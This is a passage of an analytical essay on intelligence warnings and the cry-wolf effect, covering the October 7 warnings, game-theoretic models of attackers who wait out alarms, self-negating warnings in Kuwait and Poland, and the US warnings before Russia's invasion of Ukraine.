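V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, gave some of the later warnings. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass invasion, known as Jericho Wall, and from 2022 V. argued that Hamas was training to carry it out, though she could not say when it would. As time passed without an invasion, most colleagues came to see her as overly dramatic, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the military inquiry.

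This is the strongest evidence of a cry-wolf effect in the Israeli record, but much of it comes from officers explaining their own failure. They may prefer blaming an earlier false alarm to admitting that they refused to believe good evidence. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer rejected V.'s scenario as "imaginary" and called the exercises "showmanship". He objected to the idea of an invasion, not to her record.

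Israel's military later concluded from captured documents and prisoner interrogations that Hamas had nearly invaded in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, so the April 2023 alarm may have been about a real threat. According to Israel National News, the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 reported that Hamas called off an attack on Passover Eve that year because Israel had raised its alert level. Ynetnews' *What we've learned* reports that Hamas postponed it after the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, spent the holiday night with troops near the border. The article also says that Hamas twice delayed to strengthen its forces.

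The military says it learned only during the war how close the three attacks had come to happening. An Israeli alert or visit could still have deterred Hamas in April by making it think that Israel had discovered the plan. But Hamas's reported wish to build up its forces would also explain the delay, so this alarm is as hard to classify as Blue-White.

### The last night

At least five unusual signs reached Israeli intelligence on the night of 6 October. Hamas operatives were activating dozens of Israeli SIM cards, rocket units were moving, and senior Hamas officials were behaving suspiciously. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) adds that anti-tank units had changed their deployment and that Mohammed Deif, the commander of Hamas's military wing, had entered a tunnel prepared as an emergency shelter. The military censor cleared these added details only in November 2026.

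Officers explained these signs away mainly by saying that similar things had happened before, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. A Shin Bet summary from that same night, quoted by JNS, supports this account. It called the SIM activity "not unusual" because Hamas had run similar tests the year before. Earlier signs that came to nothing therefore led officers to discount at least one of the new ones.

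Whether this was a mistake depends partly on how closely the new activity resembled the old. The Shin Bet found that Hamas had activated a similar number of cards a year earlier, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). But Ilnai writes that the number was far larger this time and that the cards covered a wider area. If Ilnai is right, the comparison should have worried the officers.

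The earlier activation, at about the same time of year in 2022, may not have been harmless either. The military now believes that Hamas came close to invading that October, so the officers may have taken reassurance from preparations for an attack that Hamas had called off.

They also assessed the signs one by one, although several weak signs can add up. Suppose the chance of an invasion on an ordinary night is one in 1,000, and each sign is twice as likely on the eve of an invasion as on a quiet night. One sign raises the chance to about 0.2 percent. Five unrelated signs raise it to about 3 percent, enough to justify waking the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. But if one harmless cause could produce all five signs, together they raise the chance little more than one sign does. Officers had such a cause in mind, because leaks from the Israeli cabinet had suggested it was considering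 killing Hamas leaders.

The commanders responded to the signs before Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m. Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, moved a 10 a.m. meeting up to 3 a.m. and later recalled his brigade commanders, according to The Jerusalem Post's timeline. At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told the other security services that the signs could point to an attack, and it later sent a team of about a dozen to the border. But the most serious attack that Finkelman considered at midnight was a local raid by at most dozens of fighters.

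Israeli officials had believed for years that Hamas was too frightened of Israel to start a large war, and this fixed belief explains this limit better than fatigue does. According to DW, the military had planned for a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that officials did not dispute the reports of Hamas's plans and training, but judged that Hamas could not defeat an alert Israeli army and failed to ask what it could do to an unprepared one.

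The belief also affected what the analysts watched. They expected raiders to approach through tunnels, so their main indicator was whether fighters' phone signals disappeared. At about 3 a.m. Finkelman heard that the phones were still active. Most of the fighters did not get their orders until about 4 a.m., and then they attacked above ground. An analyst who fully trusted this indicator would have been more reassured than a tired or distrustful one.

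Other failures had nothing to do with fatigue or the belief about Hamas. On the Friday of a holiday weekend, Unit 8200 emailed the Gaza Division a report of unusual weapons activity, and nobody opened it, according to a Channel 12 report carried by Israel National News. Commanders also avoided visible preparations that might show Hamas how Israel was watching it. The military inquiry concluded that they could have improved readiness without revealing this.

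### Separating fatigue from prior belief

Warning fatigue and prior belief are hard to tell apart because the same quiet period can strengthen both. When Hamas did not attack in April 2023, an officer could conclude that the warning system was unreliable, that Hamas was afraid to fight, or both.

The most useful evidence would be written estimates from before and after the alarm. If officers at Southern Command considered an invasion almost impossible in January 2023 and no less likely in June, the April alarm changed little. If their estimates dropped between those months and they gave the alarm as the reason, fatigue is a much better explanation. For 1973, Zeira's objection to Blue-White shows what he thought before that alert. Investigators would need similar records of what Dayan and Elazar thought in April, June and September.

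The type of warning people dismissed also helps explain why they dismissed it. Someone who has lost trust in a source would probably discount its reports of small raids as well as large invasions, whereas someone with a fixed belief would probably dismiss mainly the reports that contradict it. On the night of 6 October, commanders took some precautions against a small raid and none against an invasion. This fits a fixed belief better than lost trust, although small raids were also more common, so commanders needed less evidence to expect one.

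Investigators could also compare officers who had been through an unneeded alert with officers who had not but who saw the same intelligence. Differences in temperament would complicate the comparison. A former senior officer told Ilnai that a division commander more risk-averse than Rosenfeld would have mobilised much earlier without asking anyone.

Even good evidence from 1973 and 2023 would leave out alerts that did no harm, as Whaley's data do. To learn how often an unneeded alert leads to a surprise, historians would also need to count the Israeli alerts that were followed by years of quiet or by an attack that Israel was ready for.

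The records for 2023 are still incomplete. A committee led by retired Major General Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the military's inquiries in 2025, listed a wrong conception of Hamas first among six causes of the failure. It also found that the military had not adequately investigated how it handled Jericho Wall and the intelligence reports of earlier years, according to Israel National News. Israel's High Court has since ruled that the State Comptroller exceeded his authority in investigating some matters related to the attack, and several of his audits are to stop, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*. In October 2026 the country was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry. In Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026), critics of the government said that evidence was more likely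 to disappear the longer the country waited.

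## Opponents who create false alarms or wait them out

An enemy can benefit from a false alarm whether or not it caused one. For this reason Breznitz, the psychologist who threatened volunteers with pain and then cancelled the threat, described false alarms as offensive weapons. In his view, a few are enough to weaken the defence against the next danger, whether it comes from a storm or an enemy general. The harm depends on people remembering the false alarms. A smoke detector reacts to burnt toast the same way every time, but after many false alarms its owner may take out the battery.

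The tornado studies found a modest effect at most, so "a few" is probably too strong as a general rule. But an enemy, unlike a storm, can wait to attack until people have stopped listening to warnings, and it can create false alarms of its own.

### Planted dates, staged build-ups and delay

A false date is the easiest kind of false alarm to create, since Marovia needs only a double agent whom Teland trusts. But each false date reduces that trust. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) points out that governments can usually achieve surprise only by risking the exposure of whatever makes it possible, such as a double agent or a cracked code, so they have to decide when to take that risk and when to save the resource for something more important. An agent who has already given two false dates will have trouble persuading Teland, on the eve of a real attack, that nothing is about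 to happen.

Marovia can also discredit a genuine spy. According to Grabo, commanders have postponed attacks, or brought them forward, only because they believed the enemy had learned the date. Marovia's general staff could turn an accurate report into a false alarm by postponing the attack a few hours before it was due, and Teland would blame the spy.

Staged preparations cost more because they need real troops. Egypt passed off a deployment near the Suez Canal as an exercise, and Grabo says simple ruses like this can work repeatedly, even on an opponent who knows them. A staged build-up can be worthwhile even if no attack follows. If it costs Marovia $40 million and Teland responds with a $200 million mobilisation, Teland spends five times as much as Marovia.

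Sometimes an opponent can weaken a warning simply by delaying. On 3 October 1950 China told the Indian ambassador in Peking that it intended to intervene in Korea. American-led forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border and met no Chinese troops until 26 October. In the week before that contact, the American interagency committee recorded that China had probably become less likely to intervene openly. China then waited another month before its main offensive. Grabo believes it was partly finishing its preparations and partly drawing its opponents into a trap, but she says she cannot prove it.

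### An expert with a reputation to protect

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models warning as a game between an expert, a decision maker and an adversary. In each period the expert privately sees an imperfect sign of whether the adversary is able to attack, and decides what to tell the decision maker. The warning is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it carries no direct penalty and it proves nothing by itself. The expert wants the decision maker to take precautions now, but also wants to keep enough credibility for later warnings. The adversary can damage that credibility by delaying its attack.

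An expert may be tempted to exaggerate. Teland's service, for example, worries about an attack but does not pay for the mobilisation, so it may want the cabinet to mobilise on weaker evidence than the cabinet would require. The risk of a false alarm discourages the service from exaggerating.

In the invented figures below, the service values a warning at $250 million times the chance that Marovia can attack. A warning followed by no attack costs it $150 million in lost influence.

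| | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that Marovia can attack** | 40% | 80% |
| **Value of warning, to the service** | $100 million | $200 million |
| **Expected loss of influence if Marovia attacks whenever it can** | $90 million | $30 million |
| **Expected loss of influence if Marovia holds off half the time** | $120 million | $90 million |

If Marovia attacks whenever it can, the service gains by warning on weak signs as well as strong ones. If weak and strong signs are equally common, Marovia can attack in 60 percent of the cases that prompt a warning. If Marovia holds off half the times it could attack, the service still gains by warning on strong signs, but warning on weak ones now does it more harm than good. It therefore warns only on strong signs, and Marovia can attack in 80 percent of those cases.

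An opponent's delay makes a correct warning more likely to look false, but it also gives the intelligence service a reason to warn only when the evidence is strong. Kolb and Conitzer show that both the expert and the decision maker can end up better off against a strategic adversary than against a non-strategic one.

In Teland, this depends on how harshly the cabinet judges a quiet month. Ministers who suspect that Marovia is holding off should blame the service less when nothing happens. But if a quiet month costs the service less than $125 million, it will gain by exaggerating again. If the cabinet forgives every apparent false alarm, it protects honest analysts but does less to restrain alarmist ones.

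Kolb and Conitzer also find that the expert's ability to exaggerate sometimes helps the decision maker, because it can lead to more defensive action, which gives the adversary more reason to delay. If Marovia can attack only in certain months, it may lose the opportunity by delaying. But the decision maker in this game knows that the expert may exaggerate and allows for it, so the result does not justify a service inflating its estimates for ministers who take them literally.

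### Public alerts against terrorists

A government that warns the public about terrorism has a similar problem. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) models it as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A warning makes people alert, and the terrorists may defer their attack in response. The public sees only that nothing happened, may take the warning for a false alarm, and then responds less to the next one.

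Suppose a warning has been in force for a month, and a terrorist group is holding back because of it. If the government lifts the warning, the group can attack people who are no longer alert. The warning will also look like a false alarm, so a new one a few weeks later would achieve less. The government therefore has a reason each week to extend the warning, and the alert can last a very long time.

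The government may foresee this and save its warnings for the gravest intelligence. People will then take the warnings more seriously, but the country will spend most of the year at a lower warning level, and the group will choose that time to attack.

Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of false alarms can lead to either prolonged warnings or more attacks at lower warning levels, even without incompetence or political manipulation. A long alert is therefore weak evidence that officials are exploiting fear.

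They also find that terrorists who are readier to attack may attack less often, perhaps because the government has more reason to keep a warning in force. A rise in the cost of issuing warnings can also lead a government to issue them more often, so predicting the effect of a change by looking at only the government or only the terrorists is risky.

Bakshi and Pinker recommend deciding on warnings separately from security deployments. Extra police at railway stations can make an attack harder without reducing the public's attention to warnings, provided the government does not announce a new alert each time it sends them.

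An attacker also affects which remedies work. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, analysed a game between an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey. They conclude that announcing drills in advance helps and that more accurate detection can prevent much of the waste from false alarms. Accurate detection helps less against terrorists who defer their attacks, because even a correct warning may look false.

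It is unclear whether terrorists wait out public alerts. John Mueller argued in Slate that if warnings had only delayed dedicated terrorists, the terrorists should have attacked once the alarm faded, and that this does not seem to have happened. They may have lost their chance or given up, but a simpler explanation is that few of the warnings, which Mueller says rested on vague intelligence, concerned an attack that anyone was about to carry out.

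### What waiting is worth

Suppose Teland has mobilised and Marovia is deciding how long to wait before attacking. Marovia would end up $50 million worse off if it attacked a fully alert Teland and $550 million better off if it attacked a completely unprepared one. Teland's response loses a tenth of its remaining strength each quiet week, whether because ministers lose trust, soldiers get tired or employers want their workers back. Keeping its own army at the border costs Marovia $30 million a week.

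After n weeks, Marovia's net gain in millions of dollars is

550 − 600 × 0.9ⁿ − 30n

| Weeks waited | Teland's remaining response | Result of the attack | Cost of waiting | Net gain to Marovia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | −$50 million | $0 | −$50 million |
| **2** | 81% | $64 million | $60 million | $4 million |
| **4** | 66% | $156 million | $120 million | $36 million |
| **7** | 48% | $263 million | $210 million | $53 million |
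| **10** | 35% | $341 million | $300 million | $41 million |
| **14** | 23% | $413 million | $420 million | −$7 million |

Teland's first response made an immediate attack unprofitable, but an attack becomes profitable after two weeks. Marovia does best by waiting seven weeks, because an eighth would cost $30 million and add only about $29 million to its gain from the attack.

Even if Teland's analysts knew all these figures, they could not confidently tell the cabinet which week to expect an attack. Marovia's net gain from attacking at any point between four and ten weeks is within $17 million of the maximum, so a forecast of rain or a late fuel delivery could easily determine the date.

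Teland could prevent the attack by making its response fade more slowly. If it rotated its units so that the response faded by 5 percent a week instead of 10, Marovia would lose money by attacking, however long it waited. Teland could also use the time to lay minefields and build shelters. If this reduced the value of an attack by another $10 million each week, Marovia would again have no profitable week to attack. Minefields work just as well after the cabinet stops worrying, so they are especially useful against an opponent who is waiting for that to happen.

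### How long attackers can wait

Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, consider an attacker with unlimited patience. A predator approaches its prey through a forest that makes random noises. The prey cannot distinguish the noise of the predator's steps from these natural noises, so the predator always steps when the forest is noisy and has to decide whether to risk a step when the forest is silent.

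If the prey is unsuspecting, the predator can leave no trace by moving only during natural noise. If the prey is already suspicious, the predator also has to move during some of the silences. The prey then expects the forest to be very noisy if a predator is there, so a single silence is reassuring. Suppose the prey thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a predator is present, and expects noise 95 percent of the time if there is one and 30 percent of the time if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, one silence lowers the chance of a predator to less than 7 percent. After that, the predator moves only during natural noise.

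The lull before a real attack can reassure analysts in the same way. In the equilibria Noor and Payró study, a predator that does not hide perfectly must at some point produce streaks of noise that become more likely to continue the longer they last. Analysts could therefore check whether a burst of military activity is lasting longer than similar bursts did in earlier years.

But Noor and Payró's predator loses nothing by waiting, and its prey thinks only about the present. A real army has to pay and feed its troops, and more people learn of its plan as time passes. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that the plan leaks and Marovia has to call off the attack. Its best expected gain then falls from $53 million to about $16 million, and it should attack after four weeks instead of seven. At 10 percent a week, the best expected gain is less than $1 million. Bad weather can also limit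 the gain from waiting. If the roads will turn to mud after three weeks, Marovia can gain at most $23 million, even with perfect secrecy.

Grabo's point that commanders can easily change the date of an attack is more plausible for a delay of a few days than for one of several months. But waiting is not always a burden, because an attacker may need the time, as Syria did in 1973 and Hamas reportedly did before October 2023.

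In these cases, and in Hitler's repeated postponements, there is little evidence that the attacker delayed to wear out the defender. Egypt's yearly exercises are a better example of deliberately making preparations look routine. The formal models show that waiting for an opponent to relax can be a sensible strategy, but not that attackers often use it.

A defender still should not assume that the danger has passed just because a long wait would be too great a burden for the enemy. The Dutch went through six months of alarms, whatever Hitler's reasons for delay.

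## Warnings that prevent the attack they predict

An opponent that finds its target ready for war may abandon the attack rather than postpone it. If a warning made the target ready, the warning prevented the attack it predicted. This explains Teland's quiet autumn only if Marovia intended to attack, the warning caused Teland to respond, Marovia noticed the response, and noticing it changed Marovia's decision.

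### Four conditions

| Condition | What the case becomes if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| **Marovia intended to attack** | The warning was a false alarm in the strict sense. |
| **The warning caused the response** | Teland's brigades may have kept the peace, but they were going to the border anyway, perhaps for a yearly exercise. |
| **Marovia noticed the response** | Marovia called off the attack for some other reason, and the timing is a coincidence. |
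| **The response changed the decision** | Marovia saw the brigades, but a banking crisis had already made it drop the plan. |

A claim that a warning prevented an attack depends on four conditions, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose a journalist in Teland's capital looks back on the quiet autumn and sees a 50 percent chance that Marovia intended to attack. If it did, she puts the chance that the warning caused the mobilisation at 95 percent, the chance that Marovia then noticed the mobilisation at 90 percent, and the chance that this changed its decision at 50 percent. Multiplying the four gives only about a 21 percent chance that the warning prevented an attack.

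Intention is often a matter of degree. A government may move troops to extract a concession and decide later whether to invade, depending on the response. For an opponent like that, the first condition should be that it would probably have attacked if nobody had responded.

The response may also merely postpone the attack. The warning then prevented the September attack but not the war, and its value depends on how Teland uses the extra months.

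### From Merton to Handel

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a public prediction about society can lead people to act in ways that make it fail. In one of his examples, Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process. Merton later called such a forecast a suicidal prophecy.

Forty years later, writers on the 1973 war applied the same idea to intelligence. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976), which Betts quotes in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, considers analysts who predict a war that the attacker then cancels because it has lost surprise. The intelligence service has succeeded, but its prediction is now false, which discredits the analysis. In 1977 Handel included the problem among five paradoxes of intelligence. A warning leads to mobilisation, which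 leads the enemy to delay or cancel the attack, and afterwards it is hard to tell whether the mobilisation was necessary.

A warning that prevents an attack can make the next warning less persuasive. Handel told Betts that David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, complained after no attack came in May 1973 that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Egypt may have postponed that attack for its own reasons, but Elazar would have lost the same influence if his alert had stopped it.

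Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, explains Hamas's success in 2023 by another of Handel's ideas, the "risk paradox", which holds that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Wirtz also argues that surprise attracts weak attackers because it lets them achieve aims they could never achieve against an alert opponent. If so, a visible alert is most likely to stop an attacker who is weaker than the defender, since one strong enough to win anyway has less reason to care whether the defender is alert.

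### Warnings that bring on the attack

Merton's better-known idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy, is the opposite case. In his 1948 example, a false rumour that a solvent bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A warning of attack can work the same way if the warned country mobilises and its opponent responds with a pre-emptive strike.

A warning that helps to start a war is counted as correct because the attack came. The intelligence service can present it to ministers as an accurate forecast, whereas a service whose warning prevented a war can only point to a prediction that turned out wrong.

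The war of June 1967 is partly such a case. In May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria, which was untrue. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and on 22 May closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping. Both sides mobilised. According to Grabo, American intelligence had concluded before 1 June that Israel was ready to strike first, and had seen no sign that Egypt planned to. Israel attacked on 5 June. The false report set off the moves that led to war, but it was not the only cause, because the two countries had quarrelled for years.

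The fear that a warning will cause the attack it predicts can also be mistaken. Israel's leaders had this fear in October 1973, as Ikani notes, but Egypt and Syria had already decided to attack.

### Kuwait in 1961

In June 1961 Britain ended its old protection treaty with Kuwait and promised military help if the ruling family asked for it. Iraq's leader, Abdul Karim Qasim, responded by claiming Kuwait as Iraqi territory. *UK Indications and Warning*, Mobley's history of the episode, draws on declassified files of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepared Britain's intelligence assessments. In March the committee had thought an invasion unlikely and the Iraqi army fit for little more than internal security, though it described Qasim as unpredictable and perhaps unbalanced.

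From 27 June the British embassy in Baghdad reported preparations to move tanks south. The Iraqi government had also reportedly cancelled a finance official's leave so that he could draft a budget that included Kuwait. On 29 June Britain's senior official in the Gulf warned that Qasim could attack within three days. British troops went into Kuwait at the beginning of July, and Iraq did not invade.

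The warning clearly caused the response, and Iraq almost certainly noticed a British force on its border. The evidence that Qasim meant to invade is much weaker. By 3 July British aircraft were regularly photographing the border area but could not find the tanks. Haze often spoiled the pictures, so the tanks may still have been there. In mid-August the JIC called the reports of the regiment's movement unconfirmed. Some later historians doubt that Iraq had any plan to invade.

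The British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, believed that the Iraqi force had set out and then turned back. This would vindicate the warning if the force turned back because of the British landing, but his account does not date the retreat. If the tanks turned back on 30 June, the troops who arrived in July cannot have been the reason, although news that Britain was preparing to send them might have been.

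A second scare, in December 1961, gives a rough comparison. Agents again reported that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait. This time an aircraft photographed southern Iraq on 23 December, and the JIC concluded from the results that it could discount most of the reports. Britain did not land troops again, and Iraq still did not invade. The cabinet secretary complained to the prime minister about "alarmist bazaar rumors" that could lead to unnecessary and expensive military movements.

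December showed that British sources could produce alarming reports when no attack was close, although the comparison is imperfect because Arab League troops were by then in Kuwait and Qasim had seen that Britain would fight for it. The 1961 warning about Kuwait was probably a false alarm in the strict sense. Sending troops may still have been sensible, since Britain expected four days' notice at best and had promised to defend a country with a very small army.

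### Poland in December 1980

Strikes in Poland in the summer of 1980 led to the creation of Solidarity, an independent trade union that the communist government could not control. In November the Strategic Warning Staff (1980), an American warning office, judged that Soviet leaders might be losing confidence in the Polish leadership's ability to reverse the trend.

On 2 December the CIA warned in an alert memorandum that Soviet intervention in Poland was increasingly likely, according to Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising*. The next day President Carter sent Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, a hotline message, and the White House publicly described an "unprecedented" build-up of Soviet forces, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. On 4 December the CIA heard from Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, its source on the Polish general staff, that 15 Soviet divisions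 with Czechoslovak and East German support would enter Poland on the 8th, according to History Ireland's *Soviet invasion?*. No invasion took place that day.

Of the three cases in this section, Poland has the best evidence that the opponent noticed the response, because Carter wrote to Brezhnev directly. Kukliński's message is the most famous of the warnings, but it arrived a day after Carter's message to Brezhnev, so it can only have influenced what Washington did later.

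There was certainly a plan to send foreign divisions into Poland. The Wilson Center's *Report Warning of Soviet intervention* (1980) reproduces a message from those days in which two senior Polish officers endorse admitting the divisions "under the pretext of maneuvers". Kozłowski points out in *December 1980 the Soviet invasion of Poland* that Warsaw Pact exercises called Soyuz-80 were due to start on 8 December. The date therefore fits either an invasion or an exercise. Armies plan for many things that their governments never order, and this plan needed Polish officers to let the troops in, though an essay in VoegelinView treats December 1980 as a planned invasion.

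On 5 December the Warsaw Pact's leaders met in Moscow, where Stanisław Kania, the head of the Polish communist party, promised that his government would deal with the crisis itself. Kania later said that he had privately told Brezhnev an invasion would set off a national uprising, and that Brezhnev had answered that the troops would not go in for now. Kania had a motive to exaggerate his own role, but his account explains the Soviet decision not to invade at least as well as Carter's message, which was sent two days before the meeting.

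Soviet records from a year later suggest Moscow had its own reasons for being reluctant to invade Poland. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took control of the country. Soviet leaders may have been less reluctant in 1980, but the minutes weaken the case that American publicity alone held them back.

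Moscow may also have been using the exercises to frighten Kania into a crackdown. In that case, public American warnings of an invasion would have made the threat more believable, the opposite of what Carter wanted. The warnings may have strengthened Brezhnev's doubts, but the evidence doesn't show that they prevented an invasion.

According to Nelson, the US Army's intelligence staff in Europe dismissed warnings of an imminent Soviet invasion and from October 1980 warned instead that the Polish government might impose martial law. This is a retrospective claim of success and needs checking against the original estimates, but the government did impose martial law. *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980-1981* (MacEachin, 2001) recounts how Polish forces moved against Solidarity on the evening of 12 December 1981.

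MacEachin, who once ran the CIA's analysis, blames Washington's failure to foresee the December 1981 crackdown in Poland more on the mindset of the people handling the information than on any lack of it. A fixed idea of how the crisis would end could have misled them even without the alarm of December 1980. Handel's paradox might suggest a different explanation, that Washington took later warnings less seriously because the invasion predicted in 1980 didn't happen.

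### Kuwait in October 1994

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. On 6 October 1994 Iraqi forces began gathering near the border again. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that officials spoke of about 80,000 troops in the area or on their way there, with some 700 tanks. Unlike in 1961, no one seriously disputed that the troops existed.

The response was fast. US Central Command activated its crisis team at noon on Friday, according to a study of the operation published by the Federation of American Scientists. Kuwait sent most of its 18,000-member military north, and a British frigate arrived on Sunday. On Monday 10 October, Iraq announced that it would withdraw. Britain's defence secretary said the next day that he would not believe it until he saw it, but the troops left.

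President Clinton later told American soldiers in Kuwait that because they had arrived "in a very big hurry", Iraq had got the message just as quickly. The encyclopedia article *Operation Vigilant Warrior* gives some support for this, citing an Iraqi who defected to Jordan in 1995 and said that Saddam Hussein had intended a second invasion until the American response forestalled it. Others quoted there think he only wanted to provoke a reaction. *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service report on the years after the war, connects the move with Iraq's demand for a timetable to end the ban on its oil exports.

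Both witnesses had something to gain, since Clinton was claiming a success and a defector may tell his new hosts what they want to hear. The oil ban is a plausible motive, but it does not rule out an invasion. Saddam could have sent the divisions to pressure the United Nations and kept the option of invading if nobody reacted. In July 1990 he had massed troops on the same border while making demands about oil and debt, met no comparable response, and invaded.

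But the military balance had changed by 1994. Iraq still had 2,200 tanks and the largest armed forces in the Gulf, but Eisenstadt (1994), in *Iraq's Military Capabilities*, judged them much smaller and weaker than those the United States had faced in 1991. Saddam also knew by then that invading Kuwait would mean war with the United States, which he may not have believed in 1990. These changes made an invasion less likely from the start.

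The timing is compatible with Clinton's claim. Most of the American ground troops had not arrived when Iraq announced its withdrawal, but Washington had already said they were coming, and Baghdad could react to that. However, a bluff would have ended in much the same way. Once the United States and Britain had responded, Saddam would have had the attention he wanted and little to gain by keeping the divisions in the desert.

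Kuwait in 1994 is a stronger candidate for a self-negating warning than the other two cases, because the Iraqi troops were certainly there and withdrew within days of a response they could see. It remains only a candidate until someone can show what orders the divisions had. American forces captured many Iraqi government records in 2003, and these may show what the orders were.

### When prevention becomes an excuse

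An intelligence service can claim credit for any month without an attack. American officials warned of possible terrorism before the Independence Day holiday in 2015, and no attack followed. Peter Bergen, a journalist who writes about terrorism, accused them of crying wolf. Maxwell (2015), in *Chicken Little or Attacking Terrorist Strategy?*, replied that extra vigilance might have made terrorists abandon their plans, and that the government deserved credit for the safe holiday.

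Maxwell was right that Bergen could not know what the intelligence contained. But the quiet weekend was hardly evidence for either of them. If the chance of an attack was 2 percent before the warning, a quiet weekend would follow a useless warning 98 percent of the time and a perfectly effective one 100 percent of the time.

Better evidence came the day after Maxwell's article, when the FBI's director, James Comey, said that agents had arrested more than ten people in the previous weeks and that some of their plots were linked to the holiday. If so, the danger was real, but arrests rather than the public alert stopped those plots.

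A claim that a warning prevented an attack deserves belief only if some discovery could count against it. An order from the opponent that sets a date and is signed by someone with the authority to start a war is strong evidence of intention, whereas a Marovian contingency plan proves little. If the archives are nearly complete and contain no such order, the claim is probably false. Minutes of the meeting that cancelled the attack would be even better evidence than an order, especially if they record the reason.

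The date of a cancellation can help to show its cause even when nobody recorded the reason. Suppose captured files show that Marovia adopted a plan of attack on 1 September and cancelled it at some point in the next 50 days. The files remove the journalist's doubt that Marovia intended to attack, so her estimate that the warning prevented the attack rises from 21 to 43 percent. Teland announced the warning and its mobilisation on 10 September. If Marovia cancelled for an unrelated reason, and was equally likely to do so on any of the 50 days, the chance of a cancellation in the five days starting on 10 September was 10 percent. If the mobilisation was the cause, the chance might be 60 percent. A cancellation order dated 12 September would therefore raise her estimate to about 82 percent.

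An order dated 8 September would reduce it to zero, because Marovia would have given up before there was any response to notice. Historians have to date carefully when the opponent could first have known of the response. A speech, a leak or a train full of reservists may reveal it days before any brigade reaches the border.

The 82 percent figure is probably too high. Intelligence services tend to warn when preparations peak, which is also when an opponent makes its final decision, so cancellations for other reasons will often come just after a warning. Weather and unfinished preparations, the usual causes of delay in Whaley's collection, are the first alternative explanations to check.

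Few intelligence services can wait for an enemy's archives to show whether a warning prevented an attack. In *The Warning Dilemma*, published by The Defense Post, the intelligence analyst Jacob Scheidemann proposes that analysts record how the opponent's behaviour changes after a warning, such as a group that stops communicating or a suspicious vehicle that returns to its base. They would also state the probability of attack before anyone intervened. This is worth doing because a record made at the time is harder to distort later. But troops also return to barracks when an exercise ends, and a group may stop communicating because it is about to attack. The records would be more convincing if analysts also wrote down beforehand what they would expect to see if there were no real threat.

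Analysts can also test warnings without evidence from the opponent, by looking at those that produced no response. Ministers sometimes ignore a warning because they are busy or unconvinced, and such a warning cannot have prevented an attack. Suppose Teland's service called an attack 50 percent likely on six occasions, the cabinet did nothing each time, and no attack followed. If the estimates were sound and the six threats were unrelated, that would happen less than 2 percent of the time. Ministers may have ignored the six weakest warnings, but the service had still rated each attack 50 percent likely.

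## The public warnings of Russia's attack on Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain published secret intelligence about Russia's plan to attack Ukraine, partly in the hope that the warning would be self-negating, because President Vladimir Putin would drop the plan once it was exposed. Russia attacked on 24 February 2022. By then an earlier Russian build-up had ended without an invasion, at least two predicted dates for the attack had passed, and several governments that had received the warning were still unconvinced.

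### From one build-up to the next

In April 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine in what it called a surprise check of its forces. American agencies at first feared a new conflict, then relaxed when the Kremlin said the troops would return to base, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of American intelligence sharing. President Biden met Putin in June, and the White House thought the crisis was over.

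This was not clearly a false alarm. American officials had said military action was possible but had not predicted an invasion, and some of the Russian forces had not gone home. According to Muzyka (2022), the 41st Army, normally based in Siberia, stayed at Pogonovo in western Russia until that autumn, when Russia moved it to the Smolensk region.

In mid-October Biden's advisers told him that Russia was preparing to attack on several fronts in winter, take Kyiv within days and replace the government. They drew on intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to say that the US government knew of the plan. Burns and the American ambassador gave Nikolai Patrushev, a close adviser to Putin, the same message. According to Massicot (2023), Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, but Burns took his expression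 to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted.

The White House began releasing intelligence on 3 December, when it leaked to The Washington Post that Russia might use as many as 175,000 troops in an offensive early in 2022. Over the next two months American officials said that Russia planned to stage an attack on its own side as a pretext, named four Ukrainian officials they said were working for Moscow, and said that Russia planned to make a fake video with corpses and actors playing mourners. Intelligence officers checked each release to protect their sources.

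### The 16 February date

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) lists two predicted invasion dates that proved wrong. American officials thought Russia was likely to invade on 20 January. Biden later told allies that the invasion could come on 16 February, based on a 10 February assessment that Russia would attack around the 16th or 17th. On 11 February, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because the invasion could begin "any day now".

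February 16, 2022 passed without an attack. Russia said it was pulling some units back, but American officials said it had recently added perhaps 7,000 troops.

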